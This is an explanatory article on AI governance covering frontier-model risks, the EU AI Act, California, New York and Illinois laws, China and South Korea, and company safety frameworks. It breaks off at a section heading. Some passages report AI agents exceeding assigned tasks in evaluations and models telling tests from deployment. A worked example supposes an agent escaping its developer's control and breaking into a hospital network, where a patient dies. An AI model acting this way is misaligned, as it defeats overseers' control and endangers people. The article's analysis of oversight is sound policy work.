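# Compliance with AI governance frameworks and international cooperation in managing advanced AI risk

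## Why managing AI risk is said to need compliance and cooperation

AI governance covers the rules for developing and using artificial intelligence and how they are enforced. A governance framework is a set of these rules, whether a law, a code of practice, a technical standard or a company's own policy. A developer complies when it follows the rules that apply to it. States cooperate when they align their rules, share information about dangers or accept common limits.

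Many governments, researchers and AI companies believe that nobody can manage the risks of the most capable AI systems without both compliance with governance frameworks and international cooperation. In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement of this view, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They called the risks "inherently global" and said that no single state, company or international organisation could manage them all. Neither the United States nor China signed the statement.

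### The models and the risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and, when connected to software tools by its developer, carry out long tasks on its own. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters against huge datasets, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot always predict what the model will be able to do (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to that assessment, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries, and it covers evidence up to December 2025.

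Frontier models are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. If a regulator suppresses this ability so that intruders can't use it, engineers lose it too.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including accidents and loss of control) and systemic effects such as job losses. The case for international rules is based mostly on malicious use and malfunctions.

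The risk with the strongest evidence is misuse in cyber attacks. By late 2025 criminal groups and state-backed attackers were already using AI, and one developer reported an intrusion in which the attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that an AI system ran alone from start to finish.

AI capabilities have advanced a good deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while an older one failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run with the newer model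 at $168. It also notes that AISI had switched off the model safeguards (measures that limit what a model does or who can use it), no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended. The test is therefore good evidence of the models' skill, but only weakly indicates what would happen to a company with an alert security team.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less clear. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added model safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice build a weapon. Sceptics answer that a novice still has to get equipment and regulated materials and make the procedure work in the lab. Experiments have not settled the question,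 as early ones found that AI gave people little or no help beyond an internet search, while a later one found substantial help. All of them have to use harmless stand-in tasks because the real task may be illegal.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues say it requires three things: the capability to undermine human oversight, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system access to things that matter. They judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capability. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in several 2026 evaluations, including one of AISI's own, though AISI could pause its tests and tighten its controls afterwards. Some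 experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will detect problems in time.

Accidents are the more ordinary failures. Models have invented legal citations and contributed to medical misdiagnoses. Agents raise the stakes because people have fewer chances to step in before an error does damage. Building thousands of products on a handful of models does too, because a fault in one model then affects hospitals and banks at the same time.

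### The argument for common rules

From these risks, advocates of common rules reason roughly as follows:

1. Harm crosses borders. A model from one country can injure people in another.
2. A developer or state that takes precautions bears the cost, while others share the benefit.
3. Competitors who skip precautions gain ground on those who take them.
4. Therefore goodwill will produce too little precaution. Developers have to obey rules, and the rules have to reach every actor capable of causing the harm.

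Few people dispute that harm from cyber attacks or a pathogen can cross borders. The point is weaker for accidents. If a medical chatbot gives bad advice in Norway, Norway can regulate medical chatbots, whoever trained the underlying model. Much of AI safety is ordinary domestic regulation, so the argument for treaties has to rest on harms that a country can't prevent by regulating its own market.

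The point about costs describes what economists call an externality, where the price of making a product leaves out the damage to third parties. This would lead us to expect companies to take too little precaution, but they still have selfish reasons to take some, since a disaster would lose them customers and bring lawsuits. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing names cyber attacks, biological weapons and systems escaping human control among the risks. A prospectus lists nearly everything that might hurt investors, so including these risks doesn't show how likely they are, but it does show that the company would bear some of the cost. The externality is greatest for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the damage.

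The argument relies more heavily on competition, but the evidence that competition discourages safety measures is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Bengio and colleagues say that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk, for instance by delaying a release for more testing, "may" fall behind, and that governments face the same trade-off when they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which would not be expected in a simple race to the bottom, although there is little evidence on how well those measures work over time.

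One reason the rules must reach every capable actor is that capability spreads quickly. AISI compared leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them, with closed ones. On cyber tasks, the recent open models performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. A rule that binds only frontier developers therefore gives only months of protection, at least in cyber.

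Cooperation among friendly countries may therefore not be the kind that the argument calls for. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a declaration in which the United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings. The agreement puts no safety rule on Chinese developers, who produced 24 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, compared with 64.5 per cent for American developers, in the count that Bengio and colleagues cite.

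### Three things that "condition" can mean

People often call compliance and cooperation a condition of managing AI risk. This can mean any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

One position is that **cooperation is necessary**, meaning that nobody can reduce the risk to an acceptable level without it. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* takes this position, stating that "only international cooperation" can ensure AI serves humanity. Cases in which one actor's precautions failed because a rival skipped them would support the claim, as would a short gap between the leading developers and the rest. A single clear case of a state or small group containing a comparable danger on its own, such as through better defences or a lead that others could not close, would seriously weaken it.

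**The claim that cooperation is sufficient** holds that if everyone signs and obeys the rules, the risk is under control. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly, but people assume it whenever they treat a signature as the solution. The claim depends on the rules working, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. A developer could therefore follow every rule and still release something dangerous. One serious accident under full compliance would refute the claim. Supporting it would take a long record of full compliance without serious harm, plus some reason to think that the tests were detecting what they should.

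**Cooperation lowers the risk without being necessary or sufficient.** In symbols, P(harm | cooperation) < P(harm | no cooperation). Harm remains possible with cooperation, and the risk without it may or may not be tolerable. This is the most modest claim and in some ways the hardest to test, because we cannot observe what would have happened without the agreement. Support would have to come from indirect evidence, such as developers taking precautions they would otherwise have skipped, or warnings reaching another country in time to help. Evidence against it would be an agreement that changed nobody's conduct, or one that increased the risk by driving development to places outside the rules or by giving false reassurance.

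This example uses invented numbers to show how the claims relate. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another, and good precautions cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. If none takes precautions, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, about 18 per cent. If nine comply, it is 1 − (0.998⁹ × 0.98), a little under 4 per cent. If all ten comply, it is about 2 per cent.

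Partial cooperation has removed most of the risk, but the one holdout accounts for about half of what remains. A government that accepts a 5 per cent risk does not need this tenth developer to join the agreement, but a government that accepts only 3 per cent does. If the holdout gets so far ahead by skipping precautions that its own risk doubles to 4 per cent, the total rises to nearly 6 per cent, and both governments need it to join.

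Two people can agree on every number above and still disagree about whether the world needs a treaty, because they may accept different levels of risk. Facts about AI will not settle that part of the dispute.

### Where compliance can fail

"Compliance" is also looser than it sounds, because the party that promises and the party that checks differ from case to case.

At the level closest to AI development, compliance means a company following its own AI risk policy. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. When a company breaks its policy, outsiders may never learn of it, since the company holds most of the evidence. A company can also avoid a breach by rewriting the policy, or comply fully with a weak policy without making anyone safer.

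A company can also fail to comply with the law. A regulator can then demand documents or impose a fine, if the law grants it those powers and it has staff who understand the AI systems. Members of the public have no such powers when a company breaks its own policy. Companies can sometimes avoid such enforcement by moving to a country with laxer rules.

No world government can enforce a treaty between states, so other states must notice a breach and decide that a response is worthwhile. A state can cheat deliberately, for example through a secret military programme. It can also fail in good faith, because a treaty on AI would mostly govern private companies, and a government may be unable to make its own companies obey. Compliance can fail at any step: the state must pass a law to meet its treaty obligations, the law must bind the company, and the company's engineers must follow the required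 procedure.

Rules also differ in whether they are legally binding. Voluntary rules rely on concern for reputation and the wish to avoid stricter ones. In *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoting a White House statement, reports that six American companies have pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can use these deadlines to check whether a company has kept its word, even where no court would hear a complaint. The Paris signatories combined binding and voluntary rules by promising, in a political declaration, "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The effect of that promise depends on what those authorities later require.

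A precise voluntary promise that customers and employees watch closely can do more than a vague law that nobody enforces. But voluntary rules are weakest when keeping them becomes expensive and a rival has not made the same promise, and these are the conditions under which competition is said to cause trouble.

### Who disagrees

Some objectors share the view of a number of experts that catastrophic loss of control is implausible. They argue that a demanding international regime would therefore address a problem that does not exist, and that the remaining risks seem more like matters for national regulators and security services.

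Others accept the danger but conclude that democracies should stay ahead of their rivals. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*, a statement on the February 2025 summit, asked for more attention both to the risks of AI and to "the need for democracies to keep the lead". On this view, a large enough lead gives careful developers room to take precautions without falling behind. Sputnik reports President Trump as saying, more bluntly, that the United States cannot let China take the lead. Seeking a lead does not rule out cooperation (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in September 2026), but the two are in tension. The Current Affairs essay, also posted as *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, invokes the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive step looks like aggression to another and provokes the arms race that both feared. Toda Peace Institute's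 *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, rules that apply only within a democratic coalition leave too much out.

Another group would rely more on deterrence between states than on shared rules, judging by the title of one forum essay, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*.

The most practical objection concerns the drawbacks of coordination, which Bengio and colleagues list as lost sovereignty, fewer chances for countries to try different rules and learn from the results, and long negotiations among governments that want different things. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who wants governments to do more, compares their pace to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Delay matters more for AI than for most technologies because an agreement that takes five years to negotiate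 could regulate models that nobody uses any more.

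## What the law requires of developers of the most capable models

AI developers' binding duties come from domestic law, mainly in the European Union, three US states, China and South Korea. No treaty binds developers directly. Outside China, legislators have decided whom to regulate largely by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

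In the EU and the three states, the developer writes down how much risk it will accept and how it will stay within that limit, and regulators hold it to what it wrote. None of their laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, every company that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

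Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

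Article 55 adds four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Developers can't tell from such short provisions how much testing is enough, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance some other way.

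Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. A company that follows this chapter works through five steps:

1. Identification. It always examines four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation) and looks for others specific to its model.
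2. Analysis. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Independent evaluators normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.
3. Acceptance. It compares the results with criteria it set in advance, in the form of measurable tiers of capability, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced it.
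4. Mitigation. It adds model safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, and security against theft of the model.
5. Reporting. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, a Model Report explaining why release is acceptable. The report is due by the day of release, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish within 15 working days.

The third step matters most and is the hardest to enforce. The company must justify its criteria, and the AI Office can dispute them, but two signatories can still accept different levels of risk for similar models.

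The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

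The Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

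### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU figure. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the starting date as 1 January 2026.

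The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or evading the control of its developer or user. This leaves a gap for cyber misuse, the risk with the strongest evidence, because criminals who direct a model through an attack step by step are arguably providing the oversight.

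A large developer must publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework must cover, among other things, capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections apply), security against theft, and the company's internal use of its models. The developer must also follow its framework, so commitments that used to be voluntary are now legally binding.

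The developer still decides what to commit to. It must describe its approach to third-party evaluation, but it does not have to hire an evaluator. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report with each model release. Smaller developers need to include little more than the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, while large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. About every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Few other rules cover internal use, though a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. The law also forbids retaliation against safety staff who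 report a serious danger or a violation.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amended text, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats most of California's definitions almost word for word, including both thresholds, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

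New York goes further in how it administers its law. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will run the system, can write further reporting rules, and will charge large developers for its costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges.

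Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws but failed to get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Such an audit can reveal that a developer has violated its framework, but it won't do much about a framework that is weak to begin with.

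The rest of the Illinois law takes effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and that the framework duty begins a year later, at the same time as the audit duty. The firm argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide. This argument is convincing for published documents, which anyone in the country can read, but a future Congress could still override all three laws.

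California has started to regulate AI auditors without requiring audits. A law signed in September 2026 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The companies they assess may pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one, though a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm. A companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law after that date (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois will need its first audits a year before California's registry is due.

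The states differ most visibly on how quickly a developer must report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and developers there report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In all three states the limit falls to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

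California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois. Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, although SB 53 lets safety staff sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers. A company with little revenue must still report incidents if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

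### The federal order

The nearest federal counterpart is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help the government choose those partners.

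The order places no binding requirements on developers. It describes the arrangement as voluntary and specifies that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It does direct federal agencies to take steps such as strengthening their own cyber defences and setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

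Lawyers disagree more about what the order will lead to than about what it requires. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the order, though "voluntary in form", builds significant institutions, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes an expansion of national security oversight that stops short of licensing, and compares some of the order's tasks with those in President Biden's 2023 order. Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Developers' formal federal duties are therefore weaker than they were in 2024, though the government now has a procedure that Congress could make compulsory.

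### China and South Korea

China regulates services offered to the public, regardless of how much computation went into the model. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot, and the company applies through the CAC's provincial office before launch. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal use, as California's law does.

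The assessment mostly covers content. The technical standard behind it lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Companies test the model on questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, using both a notice that users can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's metadata.

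China relies mainly on guidance to address severe AI risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards body published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better AI risk monitoring but doesn't give developers a specific test to run. Chinese developers therefore appear to have no general duty comparable to the one in Article 55. However, regulators can delay a launch, so they may not need large fines to make developers comply.

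South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, addresses severe risk. Developers of advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, monitor for safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

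| Law | Who carries the main duties | First incident report | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
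| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m, then $3m | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m, then $3m | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| China's interim measures | Public generative AI services | No deadline specific to severe AI risks | Depends on which other law the company broke | August 2023 |

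### One company, three jurisdictions

Suppose a San Francisco company earns a little over $500 million a year, has signed the EU Code, and wants to sell in the EU, California and China. It trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP, which is twice California's threshold and twenty times the EU's.

The company's first filing may come before training begins. It has to reserve computing power in advance, so it already knows that the run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP and must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Code requires it to have a safety framework in place within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It then has five working days to give the AI Office a copy. California requires it to publish a framework on its website. One document could probably meet both requirements, although the company may redact trade secrets and security details from the public version.

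Before releasing a model in the EU, the developer appoints a representative there, completes the Article 53 documents and gives the AI Office its Model Report. For California, it publishes the transparency report by release day, either separately or within the longer "system card" that developers often publish with a model. In China, it carries out the security assessment, makes its filing with the CAC and builds in the labels. The Chinese step is the most likely to stop the release plan altogether, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

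After release, the company sends California summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has told the state about. It reviews its framework every year and generally updates the EU Model Report for its most capable model every six months. If it sells in New York or Illinois, those states' duties take effect in January 2027.

Suppose an agent running on the model goes beyond the task a customer gave it, escapes the company's control, and breaks into a French hospital's network. The network goes down and a patient dies. Under the Code, the company has ten days to report the death to the AI Office, or two if the damage to the hospital's operations is serious and irreversible. In California, loss of control that causes a death is a critical safety incident, and the definition has no geographic limit. The company has 15 days to tell the Office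 of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if other people are in imminent danger. China's AI rules don't require the company to report the death in France. If the agent had damaged a network in China, the country's general cybersecurity rules could have required a report within hours.

The authorities then have quite different powers. The Commission can investigate, test the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the report and can pass it to other agencies. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53 for a breach such as a late report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow the company's own framework, but not for the death itself. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of this size, 3 per cent is about $15 million,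 so the maximum is €15 million. With revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would rise to $600 million, while California's would still be $1 million per violation.

The laws differ more when thieves copy a model's parameters and nobody is hurt. The EU Code gives the company five days to report the breach. In California and New York, the theft is not a critical safety incident, because the definition covers stolen parameters only when the theft leads to death or bodily injury, by which time a warning would be much less useful.

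### What a compute threshold catches and misses

For a standard language model, a common estimate of training computation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as in the example above.

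Legislators like to set thresholds by training computation because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while capabilities are hard to predict. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and it costs so much that universities and small companies fall below the threshold without needing a written exemption. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and some dangerous models can be made with little of it.

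Distillation is the clearest case of a capable model falling below the compute thresholds. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one, and the student acquires much of the larger model's skill. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold and under 3 per cent of California's. The Commission's guidelines also count computation used to generate artificial training data, which brings the student closer to the EU threshold. California's SB 53 has no explicit rule on this.

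Developers can also shift computation from training to use. Many recent models improve their answers by working through a problem at length, or by producing many attempts and choosing the best. None of that computation counts as training, so a user with a large budget can get much better results from a model below the threshold.

Better training methods also make any fixed compute threshold less effective. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025 would take 1.25×10²⁵ in 2028. It would have the same dangerous abilities and still be above the EU threshold, but far below California's.

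Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model may take very little computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. California's definition depends on the computing power a person has used or intends to use, so someone who makes a small change to another company's model would probably fall outside it.

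The threshold can also wrongly catch a large model that is no more dangerous than its smaller rivals. The EU can correct both kinds of error, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

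The NSA's approach, which tests what a model can do, avoids much of this. A distilled model that is good at hacking can qualify however little computation went into it. But because the tests are classified, developers cannot work out for themselves whether they are covered. The tests also measure only cyber skills, so they would not detect that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer also decides whether to submit the model for testing at all.

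## What companies have promised, and how their own safety frameworks work

Company safety frameworks are older than the laws that now rely on them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Regulators may enforce different frameworks from the best-known ones. Anthropic covers California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. The promises that people usually quote come from the older policies, which remain largely voluntary.

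### From a dangerous capability to a decision

Companies write their frameworks by starting with a harm and working backwards. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes each foreseeable route to severe harm and sets a capability threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two tiers for each danger. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a "Critical" one could open up new routes.

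Thresholds are written as descriptions, and no test can give a simple yes or no on whether a model has crossed one. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Engineers and biologists can reasonably disagree about whether a given model meets that description. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

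Engineers then test the model. They have to give it the software tools and computing time that a determined attacker would use, or they will underestimate what it can do. A model's abilities can also grow between rounds of testing, so Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels and examines any model that crosses one more closely. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the best tests kept changing. Its staff now write an argument about each model's risk, which is more flexible but makes it harder for outsiders to say that a model failed.

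If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds model safeguards and security against theft. The safeguards can include classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers. Google grades security on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. For models that could greatly help with cyber attacks, Google recommends a strengthened level 2, which is meant to stop insiders and well-funded attackers other than states. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but judges that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

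At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether to release the model. If their case for release relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A critique on the Frontier Risk blog, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version's stronger security but objects that Google still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

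The last part of a framework is the procedure for changing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve explained how they would update their policies, but only eight set conditions for halting development plans. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

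### When each company would stop

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
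| Delaying release | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations | At High, no release "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" | Release "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" |
| Stopping development | The same promise, in the same two situations | At Critical, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" | Development can continue if Google judges its security against theft "adequate" |
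| Allowance for rivals | No promise to delay while a careless rival is close behind | May "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections | May count rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason that its own release adds little risk |

Anthropic's promise to delay covers only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Even then, the promise applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that any competitor that does have one has contained the catastrophic risk. If a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case that most worries advocates of common rules, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider"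 pausing.

OpenAI's promise looks firmer. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires protections during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. It also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what protections would meet a Critical standard. The weak point is the word "sufficiently". The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

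OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements in response to a rival, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the rival's.

Google reviews the danger of misuse only before releasing a model outside the company. For automated AI research, the review also covers risky internal uses. Google says its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them.

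So all three companies make some of their precautions depend on what their competitors do. Judging by the texts alone, they may sincerely believe that one company's caution achieves little, or they may want a way out of an expensive promise.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

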